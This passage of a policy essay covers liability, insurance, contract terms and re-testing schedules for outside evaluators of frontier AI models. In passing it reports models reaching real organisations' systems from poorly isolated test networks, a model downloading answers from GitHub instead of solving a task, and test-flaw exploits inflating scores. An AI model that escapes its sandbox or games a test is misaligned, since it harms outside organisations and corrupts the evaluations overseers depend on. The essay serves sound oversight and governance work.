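An outside researcher who tries to break a model's safeguards may violate the developer's terms of use and worry about prosecution for hacking. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar) describes a working paper in which 23 AI experts called for legal and technical protection for good-faith testing. The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that it should not prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), but that policy doesn't stop private lawsuits, and tests for bias or dangerous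 advice may not count as security research.

Victims lose little from this protection if it covers only attacks on systems whose owners have a reason to expect the test. A rule that protected all "good-faith AI evaluation" might also protect an evaluator whose model broke into an unrelated company, because the evaluator meant no harm. The rule should therefore exclude damage to outsiders.

Protecting evaluators from victims' claims is much more controversial. An evaluator might earn a modest fee for a test and then face claims for many times that amount. It could respond by refusing to run the most dangerous tests, or by hedging its report so heavily that it becomes useless. Qualified evaluators are already scarce, and losing some of them could make releases less safe.

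On the other hand, the evaluator is often the party that could have prevented the error most easily. Complete immunity for evaluators would move towards the liability gap that Brundage and colleagues warned of. In the $10 million example, immunity under separate liability would reduce the victim's recovery by only $1 million, from $7 million to $6 million, because the evaluator could never have paid most of its share. The greater harm might be that the evaluator would have less reason to check its answer key.

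Nuclear law offers a way to protect contractors without leaving this gap. Under the main international conventions, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident even if a supplier caused it, and must carry insurance or another financial guarantee. The supplier is largely protected, and the victims know whom to claim from. Under this approach, the developer in the example would pay the full $10 million.

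A good rule for AI would probably be less generous to evaluators than nuclear law is to suppliers. It could cap an evaluator's liability for honest measurement errors and make the developer responsible for the rest. The cap would apply only if the evaluator kept its records, disclosed its limits and carried insurance. It would not cover fraud, recklessness or a failure to contain the model, since an evaluator directly controls its own network. The developer would then have a reason to hire good evaluators, and an evaluator would still lose money if it did poor work.

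### What insurance would cover

Insurance could also pay the evaluator's missing $3 million, but only if the right policy applied. Policies vary a lot, and each of the common types was designed for a different risk:

| Type of policy | What it usually covers | Where it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Professional indemnity (also called errors and omissions) | Claims that the evaluator did its work carelessly | It may exclude bodily injury, such as illness from a virus |
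| General liability | Injury and damage to physical property | It may exclude professional services, lost data and AI |
| Cyber | Attacks on the policyholder's own systems, and resulting claims | It may not apply when the policyholder's model attacks someone else |
| Product liability | Harm from products the policyholder has sold | An evaluator usually sells none, and a developer's software may not qualify |

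An evaluator could hold both policies in the first two rows and still have no cover for the virus example, because its professional policy might exclude the illness and its general policy might exclude the careless test. General policies may also cover less now, because Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

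Insurance may also fail to cover computer-misuse claims. To win under the provision that Cohen and colleagues discuss, a victim has to prove intentional access. Policies normally exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and California law forbids insurers to cover a policyholder's wilful acts. A victim whose evidence shows deliberate wrongdoing might therefore win the case but collect nothing from the evaluator's insurer. This is a practical reason to add a negligence claim where the law allows one.

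Notified bodies under the EU AI Act must have appropriate liability insurance unless their member state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself. No comparable rule appears to cover evaluators of frontier models. Reed Smith advises companies selling in the EU to review their product, cyber and professional insurance before the new product liability rules apply, especially what is excluded and which policy would cover a claim. A developer could ask its evaluator to do the same. If the evaluator in the $10 million example had enough insurance to pay its $4 million share, the victim would recover everything even under separate liability.

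Private insurance may not be enough to cover the largest losses. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported that Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI was an open legal question. Anthropic also told prospective investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). This is the claimants' summary of a document in which a company has reason to list every risk it can think of. If the warning is right, changing how the parties share liability would do little for most victims of a catastrophe, because the developer and all its insurers together could not pay them in full. Governments would have to decide in advance whether to pay the rest.

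## Writing the agreement between developer and evaluator

A developer and an evaluator can agree before a test who will do what and who will pay if something goes wrong, but it is hard to find out how existing agreements handle this. Robinson noted that public reporting on the 2026 incidents did not disclose the contract terms, so outsiders cannot tell how Irregular and its customers had divided responsibility. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 class the agreement's terms as confidential information. Anyone drafting such an agreement therefore has few examples to work from.

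### Guidance available by December 2026

Several organisations promised guidance after the incidents. In August, OpenAI promised a review of outside testing that was meant to produce clearer procedures for reporting incidents. It appears to have published no results by December 2026, but it did publish two related documents. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that in September the company named four areas for outside assessment and seven principles for the work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, includes protocols on scope, disputes and publication for assessors who work inside the company. Those protocols are less useful for a test on the evaluator's own network, which is where Irregular's test went wrong.

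Irregular promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely, but apparently had not published it by December. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the institute changed its internet controls, monitoring and test design before resuming most of its evaluations. On 12 October, AISI also published its view of which technical practices frontier developers most urgently need and how it will develop them with industry.

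Some guidance predates the disclosures. NAAIMES (2026) covers how to choose and run evaluations. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, drew on workshops held in late 2025 to examine the risks of giving outsiders access to frontier models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists what an evaluator's report should record, including the model, its tools, its safeguards and the computing budget, but the list omits network access. None of these documents appears to be a contract template.

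### From a list of duties to a table

The parties can draft the central part of the agreement in four steps:

1. List every duty, from choosing the test to publishing the result. Past failures help here, because the parties can ask what somebody would have had to do to prevent each one.
2. Name one party that answers for each duty, and a job title within that organisation. Others can help with the work, but only one party has to explain a failure.
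3. State what evidence will show that the party did the work. A log of blocked connections is evidence that a network is sealed, while a signed promise that it is sealed only repeats the duty.
4. State what happens if the evidence is missing. For most safety duties the run should not start, because a refund would not help a company whose database a model has already entered.

The table below does this for an invented cyber evaluation. The evaluator runs the test on its own network and uses the developer's model remotely.

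| Duty | Who answers for it | Evidence | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of test | Evaluator | A plan, dated before the test, with the claim to be tested, the tasks and the budget | The developer may not cite the score in support of that claim |
| Model version and safeguards | Developer | The exact version and a list of disabled filters for each run, signed by a named engineer | The run does not start |
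| Network isolation | Evaluator | A list of every outside address the test machines can reach | The run does not start |
| Check before the run | Developer | A record, made that day, of attempts to reach the internet from inside the test machines | The developer withholds access to the model |
| Live monitoring | Evaluator | A rota with a named person for every hour, and response times to planted alerts | The run stops until someone is on duty |
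| Power to stop | Evaluator | A timed practice stop before the first run | The developer cuts off the model |
| Log retention | Evaluator | Retrieval of an old run that the developer picks at random | The evaluator pays to reconstruct the record |
| Notice to victims | Evaluator | A copy of each notice, with the time of sending | After 24 hours, the developer sends the notice |
| Interpretation | Evaluator | A signed statement of what the score implies about the developer's danger threshold | The developer acts as if the model had crossed the threshold |
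| Publication | Evaluator | A dated report that marks every redaction | After 60 days, the developer may publish the full report itself |

Some evaluators would object to the developer checking their network. Anthropic now asks evaluators to verify their own configuration, which is quicker and keeps the developer away from secret test material. But an engineer who wrongly believes a network is sealed may repeat the mistake when checking it. An engineer from the developer could check the network in minutes by trying to connect to a few outside addresses, without seeing any of the exercises. If the test runs on the developer's machines instead, the parties should swap roles in the isolation and checking rows.

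Both parties should be able to stop a run, since the evaluator controls the machines and the developer controls the model. In the table, only the evaluator has a duty to stop it, because its staff are watching the run and because, if both had the duty, each might wait for the other to act.

The evidence for the safeguards has to cover each run, because the settings can change between runs. AISI, for example, can switch off developers' filters itself. The evidence also has to identify the model version used in each run. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. A report on "o3" could therefore mix results from several versions.

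Interpretation needs a signed statement because a raw score can mislead even when it is recorded correctly. The OpenAI playbook describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, where the model at first appeared able to complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours. METR's reviewers found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the test, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes. In another test, by UK AISI, a tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising. A developer that saw only the score from the smaller budget might think it had found the model's limit.

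Before signing, the parties should walk through a hypothetical incident, such as a model reaching a real company's website at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The table should show who receives the alert, who stops the run and who contacts the company. If two people give different answers, the parties should revise the table.

### Splitting a duty marked "shared"

Drafters often mark a duty "shared" when both parties care about it. Suppose the row for network isolation read "shared". The developer writes a prompt telling the model that it has no internet access, and assumes the evaluator will build the network to match. The evaluator builds a network with a connection for installing software, and assumes the developer would have objected if it wanted no connection. Both have worked on isolation, but neither has checked that the prompt matches the network. Anthropic and Irregular had a mismatch of this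 kind.

The parties can split the row by asking what each will actually do:

- The developer writes down which outside addresses the model may reach, and makes the prompt match the list.
- The evaluator builds the network and blocks everything else.
- The developer tests the finished network from inside, and releases the model only if the result matches the list.

Each task now has one owner and a written record. If the network turns out to be open, people can check the records to see whether the list was wrong, the evaluator built something else, or the developer skipped the test.

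The list has to be specific. Robinson describes how the American firm Frontier Security tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The network blocked most of the internet but allowed some sites so that the machines could maintain their software. One of these sites, GitHub, also held the answers to the test, and the model downloaded them instead of solving the task. A rule such as "no internet except for software updates" would have sounded safe to both parties, so whoever writes the list also needs to check what else is available at each address.

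The other rows can be split in the same way. For notice to victims, the evaluator could identify and contact them while the developer checked that the notice had gone out. The evaluator is usually better placed to contact victims because it holds the network records and knows whether several customers' models attacked the same site. However, the confidentiality terms must allow it. The excerpts from OpenAI treat everything an unreleased model produces as confidential, with an exception for disclosures required by law but none for warning a victim. An agreement should add that exception so that nobody has to wait for a lawyer's permission during an incident.

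### Three terms for defects that surface later

Faults in a test environment may be discovered months after the test. In an October 2026 SC Media commentary, a security practitioner proposed three contract terms for this situation. No developer or evaluator appears to have said publicly that it has adopted them.

The evaluator would first have to keep a dated record of each run's configuration. The record would show the version of the test software, the network access actually in effect, the list of targets, the model and its safeguards, whether the customer shared machines with others, and where the evaluator keeps the full evidence.

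The evaluator would also have to notify a customer of any serious defect in a system used in the customer's runs, even if it found the defect while testing for someone else. Ordinary incident clauses cover only problems in the customer's own test. The notice would identify the affected runs and the control that failed, and state whether any outside network activity occurred and what evidence the evaluator had not yet found.

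Finally, a customer could require the evaluator to check whether any newly discovered defect affected its past runs, and to report the result. This would help smaller customers most, because frontier developers can often get this information through their existing relationships.

The Irregular case suggests that the configuration record would be the most valuable of the three. Irregular told OpenAI about the problem two days after learning of it from Anthropic, so a duty to notify would have saved little time. Finding the affected runs took much longer, and Anthropic's first search missed some of them. Anthropic could have looked up most of them if it had a reliable record of network access for every run.

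But the record would have helped only if someone had tested whether the machines could reach the internet. If the software had copied the intended setting into the record, every affected run would have been marked "no internet". The evaluator should therefore have each test machine try to connect to an outside address at the start of a run and record the result.

The records would need little storage. At 5 kilobytes each, records for the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search would take up about 0.7 gigabytes. Full transcripts need far more space, and skilled engineers would have to build the software that captures settings automatically. A small evaluator might have to raise its prices or run fewer tests. It could start by keeping records for tests with internet access or reduced safeguards, where an error could harm outsiders.

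Confidentiality is a harder objection. If an evaluator with only four large customers warns three of them about a defect, those three may guess that the evaluator was testing the fourth company's unreleased model. The configuration record could also reveal the targets in a secret exercise, which the developer might then use in training. SC Media partly answers this objection by leaving out other customers' information and limiting notices to material defects in systems the customer actually used.

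The parties could go further and agree that a notice will describe the defect and its dates but not who discovered it. The evaluator could keep the detailed record and give the developer only a fingerprint of it, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Each customer would also have to agree in advance that the evaluator may tell others about faults in the evaluator's own systems. Otherwise one contract could forbid the evaluator from sending a warning that another requires.

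Lawyers may worry that sending a notice admits fault. The agreement can provide that it does not, although an injured outsider could still try to use the notice as evidence. An evaluator that delays a notice for this reason could end up worse off, because more people might be harmed in the meantime.

### Passing terms on to subcontractors

For a cyber test, the developer's list of pre-approved subcontractors should include companies that host machines or store logs, as well as those that write or grade exercises.

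The evaluator also has to pass the relevant duties on to its suppliers. Suppose it promises to keep logs for two years, but its hosting company deletes them after 30 days. The evaluator has broken its promise even though no one decided to delete evidence. It can also fail to give a promised defect notice if the host has no duty to tell it about faults. Before signing, the evaluator should compare every deadline in its own agreement with those in its suppliers' contracts.

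### Indemnities, caps and insurance

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, such as the cost of a claim by an outsider. A liability cap limits how much one party to a contract can recover from the other. Neither clause has a published standard for AI safety tests. A low cap can easily cancel most of a generous indemnity.

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $400,000 for a test, and the contract caps the evaluator's liability at the fee. The evaluator fails to isolate the test network, the model breaks into another company's systems, and a court orders the developer to pay that company $6 million. The developer can recover only $400,000 and bears the other $5.6 million. If the contract had a separate $5 million cap for isolation failures, and the evaluator had insurance to cover it, the developer would bear $1 million.

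A fair starting point is for each party to indemnify the other for failures in its own rows of the table. The evaluator would cover claims caused by an open network, and the developer would cover claims caused by a model with fewer safeguards than it had declared. If both parties contribute to an incident, as when the network is open and the prompt tells the model it is offline, the agreement should let an arbitrator divide the cost according to each party's contribution. Without this clause, each party could demand that the other pay the whole amount.

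Even with an unlimited indemnity, which developers might prefer, a developer can recover only what the evaluator and its insurer can pay. Irregular raised $80 million in 2025, according to Robinson, so it could probably afford a larger commitment than a small non-profit. Developers that demanded the same terms from every evaluator might lose some whose expertise they need. It would be more realistic to set a separate liability cap for each type of failure, with the highest cap for isolation failures, where the evaluator has the most control and outsiders could be harmed most.

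In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury to the other party. A cap on damages might therefore protect an evaluator that misconfigured a network by mistake, but not one that deliberately damaged the developer's systems.

The insurance clause should require proof, before the first run, that the policy covers damage a model does to a third party's systems, and should set how long the cover must last. Professional policies often pay only for claims made while the policy is in force, regardless of when the mistake happened. Anthropic discovered one of its incidents seven months after the run, so an evaluator that cancelled its policy right after a test could be uninsured when the claim arrived. Keeping the cover for three years after the last run would reduce that risk. The policy should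 also allow the evaluator to warn victims immediately, because some insurers restrict what a policyholder may say about an incident without the insurer's consent.

### Why the agreement cannot bind an injured outsider

A contract limits the rights only of those who agreed to it. Hugging Face had not signed anything accepting the risks of OpenAI's test, so no clause between OpenAI and an evaluator could have reduced what Hugging Face could claim. In the $6 million example, the injured company can sue the evaluator for the full loss despite the $400,000 cap, if the law gives it a claim. The cap and the indemnity affect only how the developer and the evaluator split the cost afterwards.

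The agreement does not bind governments either. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI announced its new evaluation agreements in the same week that California sued it. Those agreements cannot limit the penalties that the state seeks, whatever their terms.

However, a contract can give outsiders extra rights. For instance, a 1999 English law allows the parties to let someone outside the contract enforce one of its terms. A developer and an evaluator could use this to give any organisation the developer's model attacks a right to prompt notice and a copy of the relevant logs. Commercial lawyers usually exclude such rights to avoid unexpected claims, but it would make sense to allow at least these two, because victims often have no other way to learn what happened.

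### The freedom to publish bad news

An evaluator that cannot publish an unfavourable result may still help the developer, but the public will hear only good news. OpenAI's agreements show how much these terms can vary, even within one company:

| Agreement with OpenAI | What the evaluator may publish | OpenAI's control |
|---|---|---|
| Contract excerpts released in November 2025 | Non-commercial research without confidential information | Written approval before publication |
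| METR and Redwood Research, July–August 2026 | A broad summary | Redactions that the evaluators could not independently disclose |
| Apollo Research, November 2026 | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | Redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce, November 2026 | No results about models used only inside OpenAI | Pre-approval of the models, documents and researchers it can use |

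METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on weaknesses in its monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Readers of the public summary could not judge how serious the omitted material was. There was good reason to withhold details of weaknesses attackers could still use, but much less reason to stop the evaluators from saying that OpenAI had removed something.

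Apollo's terms are better in this respect. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes them at length. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

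This rule guards against publishing office gossip as fact, but the evaluator also needs to hear from employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report that a manager suppressed a test is unlikely to accept those conditions. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that embedded evaluations have no common standards yet. An agreement could solve this problem by providing a confidential channel for safety concerns while still requiring the evaluator to verify anything it publishes.

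Restrictions on access can have the same effect as a veto on publication. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible or a security risk. Each reason can be legitimate, but together they could cover almost anything. The agreement should let the evaluator list every refusal in its report, with the reason given and the conclusion the refusal prevented it from reaching.

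Developers need some time with a report before publication to check for factual errors and repair weaknesses before attackers learn of them. Constantin reported that OpenAI's principles give developers time to fix findings and let them request redactions. A reasonable clause might give the developer 30 days to comment and restrict redactions to trade secrets, personal data and unrepaired weaknesses. An independent person named in the contract could settle disputes within another 14 days. If the developer did not respond in time, the evaluator could publish, but should still withhold details that would help an attacker.

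The evaluator's fee should be due when it delivers the report, whatever the findings and whether or not anyone publishes them. The evaluator should also be free to correct any misleading account of the result that the developer gives in public. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model completed 31 of 100 exercises but was still improving when the computing budget ran out. If the developer then announces that outside testing "confirmed" the model was below its threshold, the evaluator should be able to state publicly, without asking permission, that the model was still improving when the test ended.

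## How much testing to repeat, and how often

An accurate test report can become misleading after the developer changes the model's setup. Suppose an evaluator correctly reports that a model completed 31 of 100 hacking exercises, below the developer's threshold of 40. A month later the developer gives the model a web browser and more time for each task, but keeps citing the score of 31. Someone needs to repeat the exercises. Qualified evaluators are too scarce to repeat every test after every change, so the parties have to agree on what should trigger a repeat, when a finding expires and how many results to check.

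### Fixed dates and triggers

A fixed date is easy to plan for and leaves little room for argument about whether a check is due. But it may fall months after an important change, and a deadline can lead to hurried work. In the public history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline, because its teams had used the extra days to get better at drawing out the model's abilities. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. That probably improved the tests, but a dangerous ability could then go unnoticed for up to three months longer.

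A trigger is an event that prompts a check whenever it happens. Few triggers require repeating everything, because each casts doubt on particular results:

| Trigger | Results now in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or further training of an old one | Every score, if the developer applies it to the new version | All the tests |
| Changed safeguards | Claims about what users can get the model to do | Attacks on the safeguards |
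| New tools, or more time or computing power | Scores obtained without them | Tests in which they could help |
| New outside technique for drawing out abilities or defeating safeguards | Claims that nobody could make the model do something | The same tests, using the new technique |
| Incident | Any claim that the incident contradicts | Tests of the control that failed, and of similar controls |
| Defect in the test environment | Every run with the defect | The affected runs, after the repair |

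Most of these ideas are not new. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, posted before February 2025, listed new tools, model updates and outside research as reasons to test again.

Triggers fail when nobody notices or reports them. The developer knows first about changes to its model, and the evaluator usually knows first about defects in its own network. But either could miss a new technique published by someone else, so the agreement should name someone to look for these. Gradual change is harder to catch. For example, UK AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models, and no single event forced it to reconsider as models improved. The safest rule is therefore to repeat a test after a trigger, and by a set date even if nothing has triggered it.

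Brundage and colleagues would base how often auditors check something on how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change at any time.

An evaluator working inside the company might notice changes without waiting for a scheduled review or a formal notice. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report that none of OpenAI's embedded assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. An assessor could easily miss a remark there about a new tool, so the developer should still have a written duty to report changes.

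### When a finding lapses

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and to expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Otherwise somebody has to decide to withdraw it. The developer usually has the best information for that decision but also benefits from keeping a favourable finding in force.

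For example, the parties could agree that the finding of 31 out of 100 lapses as soon as any of these things happens:

- The developer changes the model's weights.
- The developer gives the model a tool or computing budget that the evaluator did not test.
- Anyone shows that the model can complete 40 or more of the exercises.
- The evaluator discovers a defect in the machines it used.
- Six months pass.

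A lapsed finding may still be true, but nobody vouches for it any longer, so the developer should stop citing it until an auditor rechecks it.

OpenAI has adopted part of this idea. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. If OpenAI published those conditions, outsiders could point out when one had occurred.

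It is harder to agree on how large a change must be to require a new test. A developer may adjust the software around a model every week, and a finding that lapsed every time would be of little use. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus yet on what should trigger re-certification. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An AI developer and its auditor could plan for changes in a similar way. If the developer describes its likely updates in advance, the auditor can test some of them early and agree that they won't invalidate the finding.

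For unplanned changes, a quick test can help decide whether a longer one is necessary. The AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they show a worrying increase in ability, the institute spends another week or two on tests that involve more manual work. The most serious cases get several weeks of expert attention. The institute called it an open question how far quick tests can replace thorough ones. A quick test that misses a new ability would leave an outdated finding in force, so the fixed date should apply even if no quick test has found anything worrying.

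### Intervals in use

AI developers set their own schedules. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It also separately analyses any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already reported on. If it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. A Risk Report can describe the company as it was 30 days before publication, so with a six-month gap between reports, the newest could be seven months out of date just before the next one appears.

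Anthropic requires an outside review of a Risk Report only in some cases, such as when the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee Anthropic, can also ask for a review. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time without assessing whether it was right. The check could also be fiddly, because Anthropic put five versions of the policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the reviewer has to know which one applied on which day.

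OpenAI ties its checks to stages of development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company also plans outside assessments during training and at internal and public release, and outside investigations of critical incidents in which a model was misaligned, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. A model that stays at one stage for a long time needs something else to prompt a check. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* mentions an ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards, but the company was rewriting that framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

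The intervals in other fields are mostly longer:

| What someone checks | Regular check | Who does it | What prompts an earlier check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | Every 3 to 6 months | Anthropic, with outside review in some cases | A more capable public model or a riskier internal one |
| Anthropic's procedures | About once a year | A third party | Not specified |
| OpenAI's models and safeguards | Before each new stage | OpenAI | A critical misalignment incident (planned, by outsiders) |
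| An accredited laboratory (ISO/IEC 17011) | Part of its scope at least every 2 years, all of it within 5 | The accreditation body | A complaint or a change at the laboratory |
| A certified management system (ISO/IEC 17021-1) | Once a year, with recertification every 3 years | The certifier | A complaint or a change at the organisation |
| A US children's product (16 CFR 1107) | At least every 1, 2 or 3 years | A laboratory that the regulator accepts | A material change to the product |

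The accreditation and certification cycles suit things that change slowly, such as how a laboratory trains its staff. A frontier developer could replace its models and tests several times between visits. The yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028 has the same weakness unless something else prompts a check.

The children's-product rule lets a manufacturer use outside tests less often if it does more testing itself. *Periodic Testing*, guidance from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, explains the three options. A manufacturer with a written plan for periodic tests must use an outside laboratory at least once a year. It can wait up to two years if it follows a written plan for testing and quality control during production, and up to three years if it uses a laboratory accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 for its continued testing. In each case it may need to test more often, for example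 if results vary widely or come close to the legal limit, if it introduces new components, or if a faulty product could kill or seriously injure someone. By the same reasoning, an AI model that scores 38 on a hacking test with a threshold of 40 should be retested sooner than one that scores 5.

Two less prominent parts of the guidance may suit AI better than the intervals. A manufacturer that makes a product only in runs of less than a year does not need to test it periodically, but must test it again after any material change. Developers often replace frontier models within a year, so under a similar rule material changes would prompt nearly all repeat testing. The guidance also warns that an importer with little control over how a factory makes a product will probably have to test each shipment as if it were the first. An auditor who cannot see what a developer has changed is in a similar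 position and should treat every version as a new model.

### How many results to repeat

Suppose a developer reports N results, m of them are wrong, and an auditor repeats n of them at random. The chance of finding at least one wrong result is:

1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The top of the fraction counts the samples that contain no wrong result, and the bottom counts all possible samples. The fraction is therefore the chance of missing every error. For 200 results, the formula gives:

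| Wrong results among the 200 | Repeat 20 | Repeat 50 | Repeat 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 66% | 95% | over 99% |

If an auditor repeats 50 of 200 results and finds no errors, some of the other 150 may still be wrong. But if ten or more of the 200 had been wrong, the auditor would probably have found at least one.

If the share of wrong results stays the same, the total number of results has little effect on the chance of finding an error. When 5 per cent are wrong, repeating 20 tests finds at least one error 66 per cent of the time among 200 results and 64 per cent among 2 million. CPSC advises that testing one unit may be enough for a production run of 1,000 but not for a run of 1 million. This advice is sensible because quality is likely to vary more over a long run and a fault would reach more children, but the formula alone does not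 require a much larger sample.

The auditor is more likely to catch false results if it considers which way a developer would want to cheat. If the model in the hacking example had really completed 40 exercises, someone must have recorded nine successes as failures to get a score of 31. Repeating 20 of the 100 exercises at random would give the auditor an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one false entry. But the false entries must all be among the 69 reported failures. If the auditor picks its 20 from those, the chance rises to 96 per cent.

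The formula assumes that repeating a wrong result always exposes it, which is often untrue for AI models. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the models' randomness makes some variation unavoidable. A model may complete an exercise on one run and fail it on the next. If a repeat exposes a false entry only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of ten false entries by repeating 20 of the 200 results falls from 66 to about 40 per cent. For some errors, the auditor can avoid this problem by marking the stored answers again, since they do not change. It still has to run the model again to find out whether those answers are genuine.

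The sample also has to be random. CPSC proposed in 2010 that manufacturers choose samples by a method that gave every unit an equal chance of selection. Congress changed the law the next year, and manufacturers now have to test representative samples instead. A representative sample can be adequate for finding a worn machine part but is less suitable for finding deliberate misreporting, because a developer that helped decide which exercises were representative could leave out the false ones.

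### Results to check every time

Random checks are poor at finding a single important error. To have a 95 per cent chance of including one particular result out of 200, an auditor would have to repeat 190 of them. In Anthropic's first review, a model had entered a real organisation's systems in six of 141,006 runs. An auditor who read 1,000 of those records at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95 per cent chance. For events this rare, searching every record automatically and having people read the suspicious ones makes more sense.

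Checks that prevent harm should not be limited to a random sample of runs. If an evaluator tested whether its network was sealed before only a tenth of its runs, the other nine tenths would be unprotected. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of its research systems.

Capability tests take longer, so the auditor has to choose which to repeat. The Frontier Model Forum reports that assessors usually repeat results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Economic theory supports concentrating on some of these. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), Robert Townsend studied a lender that can see how much a borrower has earned only by paying for an inspection. In the simplest version, under the best contract, the lender inspects only when the borrower claims to be unable to repay the debt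 in full. Borrowers have no reason to make that claim falsely if it always leads to an inspection.

An AI developer gains from reporting that its model is just below a danger threshold, so an auditor should always repeat the test behind such a result. The auditor can spend less time checking a result above the threshold, because the developer would then have to add safeguards and has little reason to invent one. A good agreement would list in advance the kinds of results that the auditor will always check by repeating the test, and require the auditor to do the same for a random sample of the rest, so that the developer cannot predict everything the auditor will check.

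### Telling misreporting from chance

When an auditor repeats a test and gets a different score, the difference may mean nothing. Suppose the developer reports 12 successes in 100 runs and the auditor gets 20 in 100. The usual way to compare them is to divide the difference between the two rates by the amount that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, and p is the success rate for both sets combined. The combined rate is 16 per cent, which gives a z of about 1.5. If both testers were measuring the same thing, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 12 per cent of the time, which is far too often to justify accusing anyone. If each tester had done 400 runs and its success rate had stayed the same, z would be about 3.1, and chance would produce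 such a gap only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

The 400 runs have to be reasonably independent. Running the same 100 exercises four times each gives less information than running 400 different ones, because a model that fails an exercise once will often fail it again. If the developer and the auditor used the same exercises, they should compare the outcomes exercise by exercise.

Even a z of 3.1 shows only that something other than chance probably caused the gap. The auditor may have used better prompts, a larger computing budget or a different version of the model, and should rule these out before suggesting that the developer misreported anything. The auditor should also take care when comparing many tests, because chance alone produces a z beyond the conventional cut-off of about 2 roughly one time in 20. Across 20 honest comparisons, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will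 exceed it. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing the measures and the criteria for success before anyone sees the results, and these criteria could include the size of gap that leads to an investigation.

Some misreporting is too small to detect this way. If the true success rate is 20 per cent and a developer runs 100 exercises five times and reports only its lowest score, that score will be about 15 on average. If an auditor then gets 20, the difference gives a z of only about 0.9. The developer's computing records would be better evidence than another repeat. A pattern over several tests can also help, since the developer's score would be lower than the auditor's in six separate tests by chance only about once in 64 times.

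Random variation also matters when the parties write the conditions under which a finding lapses. Suppose they agree that the finding of 31 out of 100 lapses if a repeat differs by 5 points or more. Even if the model hasn't changed, chance alone would make the finding lapse nearly half the time. They need either more runs or a larger margin.

### Making false reports unprofitable

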